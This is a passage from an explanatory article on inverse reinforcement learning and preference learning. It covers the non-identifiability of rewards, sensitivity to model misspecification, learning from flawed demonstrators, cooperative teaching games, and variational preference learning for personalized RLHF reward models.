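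The first two rows give these routes exactly opposite relative costs, since s–a–t costs one unit less than the other two routes in the first row and one unit more in the second. The first traveller perfectly maximizes a reward and the second perfectly minimizes its opposite, so both choose the same route. An app that used the second explanation when the first was true would recommend the two routes the traveller likes least.

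Observing a perfectly optimal agent in enough different environments can remove most of the ambiguity about its reward, but it doesn't help here because the maximizer and the minimizer behave identically in every environment. The potential harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, for any policy a machine follows, there is a possible reward function under which that policy's loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

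Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They argue that simplicity fails here for the following reasons:

1. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour can also generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
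2. The last two explanations in the table need only a few lines of code on top of a description of the behaviour. One rewards whatever the person does, and the other ignores the reward. They are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Turning a realistic explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.
4. A realistic explanation has to describe each bias in detail, such as how strongly anchoring affects the price of chocolate. It is therefore probably longer than the explanations in step 2.

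The first three steps are proved, assuming the programming language can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and the evidence offered for it is how much people disagree about what is rational. But the third step alone shows that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

Their poker example makes the opposite reward less far-fetched. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

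### What assumptions can add

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. They must therefore share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A machine would need some of these assumptions too, and it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

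If people usually try to get what they want, few drivers are looking for the worst possible route. This weak assumption rules out the strangest explanations, but choosing between plausible ones, such as the scenery and the imaginary roadworks, is harder. In the poker example, it would help to see how Alice behaves when Bob's cards are visible, and how she reasons. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that both kinds of evidence need interpretation. For example, reading Alice's "program" would help only if its variables meant what their names suggest.

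Some researchers build particular biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Another approach starts with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Both approaches add assumptions, so it matters how much damage a wrong one can do.

### How wrong a model of behaviour can be

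Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this question for three common models of behaviour. They asked whether an analyst with unlimited data but the wrong model would still infer a good enough reward, judged by two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

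| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Junction model | Any, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong noise level only |

The junction model is the most robust, because it treats the most common action in each state as the best one. It gets the best routes right whatever pattern drivers' mistakes follow, as long as the best road is still their most common choice at every junction. The driver who believes there are roadworks breaks this condition by taking a slower road every day.

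None of the three models can guarantee a good reward if the analyst is wrong about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose a traveller doesn't discount, and takes the three routes as often as the maximum entropy model predicts from the prior costs. The analyst wrongly assumes that the second edge of a trip counts for only half its cost. Edge costs of 6, 0, 0, 10 and 5 then explain the trips perfectly, since the discounted route costs are 6, 5 and 5. Without discounting, the same edge costs give route costs of 6, 10 and 5. They make s–b–t look much worse than s–a–t, although the traveller prefers s–b–t.

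In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the discount factor, the analyst can't rule out a distance of about 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. The same is true of small errors about where actions lead, though this matters less on a road map, where each road leads to a known place, than for choices with uncertain consequences.

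These theorems describe the worst case, which can be strange. If the analyst in the example discounts the second edge by only 1%, costs of −193 for s–b and 200 for b–t still fit the trips and make s–b–t look worse than s–a–t. But if the analyst knows that the direct road costs 5 and rules out negative costs, the inferred cost of s–b–t is at most 5.05 and that of s–a–t is at least 6, so the ranking is correct. Skalse and Abate also suggest that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

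Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Under the maximum entropy model, a traveller takes s–a–t on 33.1% of trips if it costs 0.01 more than the other routes, and on 33.6% if it costs 0.01 less, so a slight error in the recorded frequencies reverses the inferred preference. The traveller would lose almost nothing from this mistake, but the distance measure treats it as a complete reversal because the measure ignores the scale of the rewards.

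Skalse and Abate conclude that analysts who use IRL to learn people's real preferences should be cautious, check the rewards it produces, and combine it with other evidence. They are less worried about using it for imitation, where the reward only has to produce good behaviour.

### Learning from demonstrators who share a mistake

Kim and colleagues assume a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms. It rules out the traveller who deliberately takes the highest-cost route, unless that route is only slightly worse than the best one. The analyst doesn't need to know why people fall short.

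They compare this approach with maximum entropy in an arithmetic test using the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of the five artificial demonstrators called every tool but one incorrectly. The trained model had to score a fully correct response above a response with at most one wrong call.

Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the new method preferred the correct response 70.2% of the time, and a maximum entropy method 32.3%. Rating every response equally would count as 50%, so the maximum entropy method had learned to prefer incorrect responses. When all five demonstrators were included, four of them made a wrong call for any given tool, so a method that treats common behaviour as good behaviour will learn to reward wrong calls.

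The same difficulty arises when a city's drivers believe in the same imaginary roadworks. The new method did better because it didn't assume that the majority was right. The results also depended on how the demonstrators' skills were distributed. In the grid experiment, when each new demonstrator knew more shortcuts than the last and the twentieth knew them all, the remaining error fell to 0.002, compared with 0.330 for maximum entropy.

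The language-model test shows that the method can recover a standard of correctness that no single demonstrator meets. It is weaker evidence about human values, because arithmetic has known right answers, the researchers designed the mistakes themselves, and they did not train a model to act on the learned scores. If nobody knows how far the demonstrators fall short, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on other data. To run that check for values, someone would first have to decide what good performance means.

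### When the person knows that the machine is learning

All these methods assume that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this misses a chance to teach. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare beans are and let the robot try. They also argue that the robot's goal should be to help the person get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

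In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The person teaches and the robot learns only because doing so raises the reward they share.

One example involves making paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot considers all values equally likely. First the person makes two items. Then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. With θ = 0.49, a person who ignores the robot will make two staples:

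| The person makes | Value now | The robot then makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later, because the robot learns that the two items are almost equally valuable. The person should do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). The lower limit comes from setting the two totals equal, 92(1 − θ) = 51. With an ordinary IRL method, the robot would infer that a person who makes one of each has a θ of exactly 0.5.

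Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the time. The robot then inferred the reward using maximum entropy IRL and acted alone from a random starting point. An "expert" went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A "teacher" also visited other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the teacher's demonstrations led to significantly better results on every measure, including how much reward the robot later missed.

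Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the person as moderately noisy. It learned nothing from the demonstration if it modelled the person's behaviour as random, and if it modelled the behaviour as perfect, too many rewards predicted the same path for the teacher to distinguish them.

In the experiment, a program chose the demonstrations, and real people may find this difficult. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns. For complicated tasks, an ordinary good demonstration may be easier to give. The two players also need to understand each other. If a driver takes a detour to show an app a favourite street, and the app assumes the driver is just going home, it may infer that the driver dislikes the direct road.

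The game has only one person, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing goals as a possible extension. For a navigation app, such a group could include drivers who want a shortcut and residents who want less traffic on their street.

### Inferring a person's preferences from a few comparisons

People can also provide evidence by comparing two options. This is easier than demonstrating a task because they only have to say which option is better, not find the best one. Developers of language models commonly collect comparisons between responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

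The standard reward model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the reward. This is the maximum entropy formula for a network with two routes, with rewards in place of negative costs. It also has the same weakness as the Pittsburgh model's shared weights: if people are evenly split between detailed and short answers, it gives both kinds the same reward.

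Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, solve this with a latent variable, as IO-LVM does for routes. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), works as follows with a language model:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder receives several comparisons by the same person and outputs a probability distribution over codes.
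3. The program draws a code *z* from this distribution and combines it with the numbers for a new response. A second network turns them into a reward r(A, z).
4. The formula above turns the rewards of two new responses into a prediction of which one this person prefers. Training compares the prediction with the person's actual choice.

Training maximizes a lower bound of the same form as a variational autoencoder's:

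E[log p(choice | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term now rewards predicting choices instead of reconstructing the input. The training data must record which comparisons came from the same person, but they don't need labels for what kind of person that is.

| Part | IO-LVM for routes | VPL for people |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder receives | One route | Several comparisons by one person |
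| The code describes | The costs behind one trip | One person's preferences |
| The code determines | A cost for every edge | A reward for any response |
| Step from costs or rewards to choices | A solver with noisy costs | A formula for two options |
| Main term of the loss | Fenchel–Young loss | Log-probability of the choice |
| Main test | Rebuild the same route | Predict the person's other choices |

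The most important differences are in the first and last rows. We can't tell from a single route whether a driver has unusual tastes or made a mistake, but we can from several comparisons. Suppose there are two equally common types of people with opposite preferences, and the two responses in each comparison differ in reward by 1. Each answer that fits the first type multiplies the odds that the person is that type by *e*, or about 2.7. One such answer raises the probability to 73%, and three raise it to 95%. If one of the three fits the second type instead, the probability is 73%.

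VPL also has to predict choices that the encoder hasn't received, which the route study doesn't test. Its task is easier in another respect, because it needs no solver to compare only two options.

The scale of rewards is a problem for VPL, as the scale of costs is for routes. Poddar and colleagues found that different codes could produce rewards on very different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. So they replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that option to others in the data. This puts everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but that shared scale is a convention and doesn't show whether one person cares more than another.

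### How well the codes predicted preferences

Poddar and colleagues had no large collection of comparisons from people with clearly different values, so they simulated the comparisons. In the first dataset, two users agreed about the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the order of the middle two. They built the other datasets from existing scores of language-model responses. One user always preferred the more helpful response and another the more honest one. A larger version had four users, each of whom cared about a different quality.

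The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. The distributional model in the second row learns how much people disagree about a response, but can't identify which side a particular person is on. The first four columns are for reward models based on GPT-2 and the last is for one based on Llama 2, both now old language models.

| Reward model | Pets, disagreements only | Pets, all comparisons | Two users | Four users | Two users, Llama 2 |
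|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3 | 94.9 | 49.8 | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| Distributional | 70.6 | 95.0 | 49.6 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 76.4 |

In a plot of the codes, the helpfulness and honesty users formed separate clusters, so the encoder had recovered the hidden types from a few answers each. The large gains partly reflect how the researchers built the data. They removed responses on which all users agreed or were undecided, and a model that can't distinguish two users with opposite preferences scores about 50% on the rest. When the pet comparisons included agreements, the standard model got 94.9% right. With four users, who agreed on some comparisons, VPL led by only eight percentage points. The benefit for real people therefore depends on how often they disagree.

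VPL still did better than the other models when the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's answers, and longer lists of answers made it more accurate. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information, and VPL did about as well as the standard model. In separate tests with simulated robots, VPL chose questions whose answers would reveal the most about a user's code, just as Amin and Singh's analyst chose environments that would reveal the most. Choosing questions this way halved the number VPL needed to reach the same performance.

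In the language tests, users answered two to eight questions from a fixed list, which Poddar and colleagues hope to replace with preferences that people express in ordinary conversation. That would be more convenient, but the evidence would still be choices. Suppose one person picks longer answers because they enjoy the detail, and another because they wrongly assume longer answers are more accurate. If they make the same choices, VPL gives them the same code. To find out which of them would be better served by a short, correct answer, someone would have to check what they believe about long answers.
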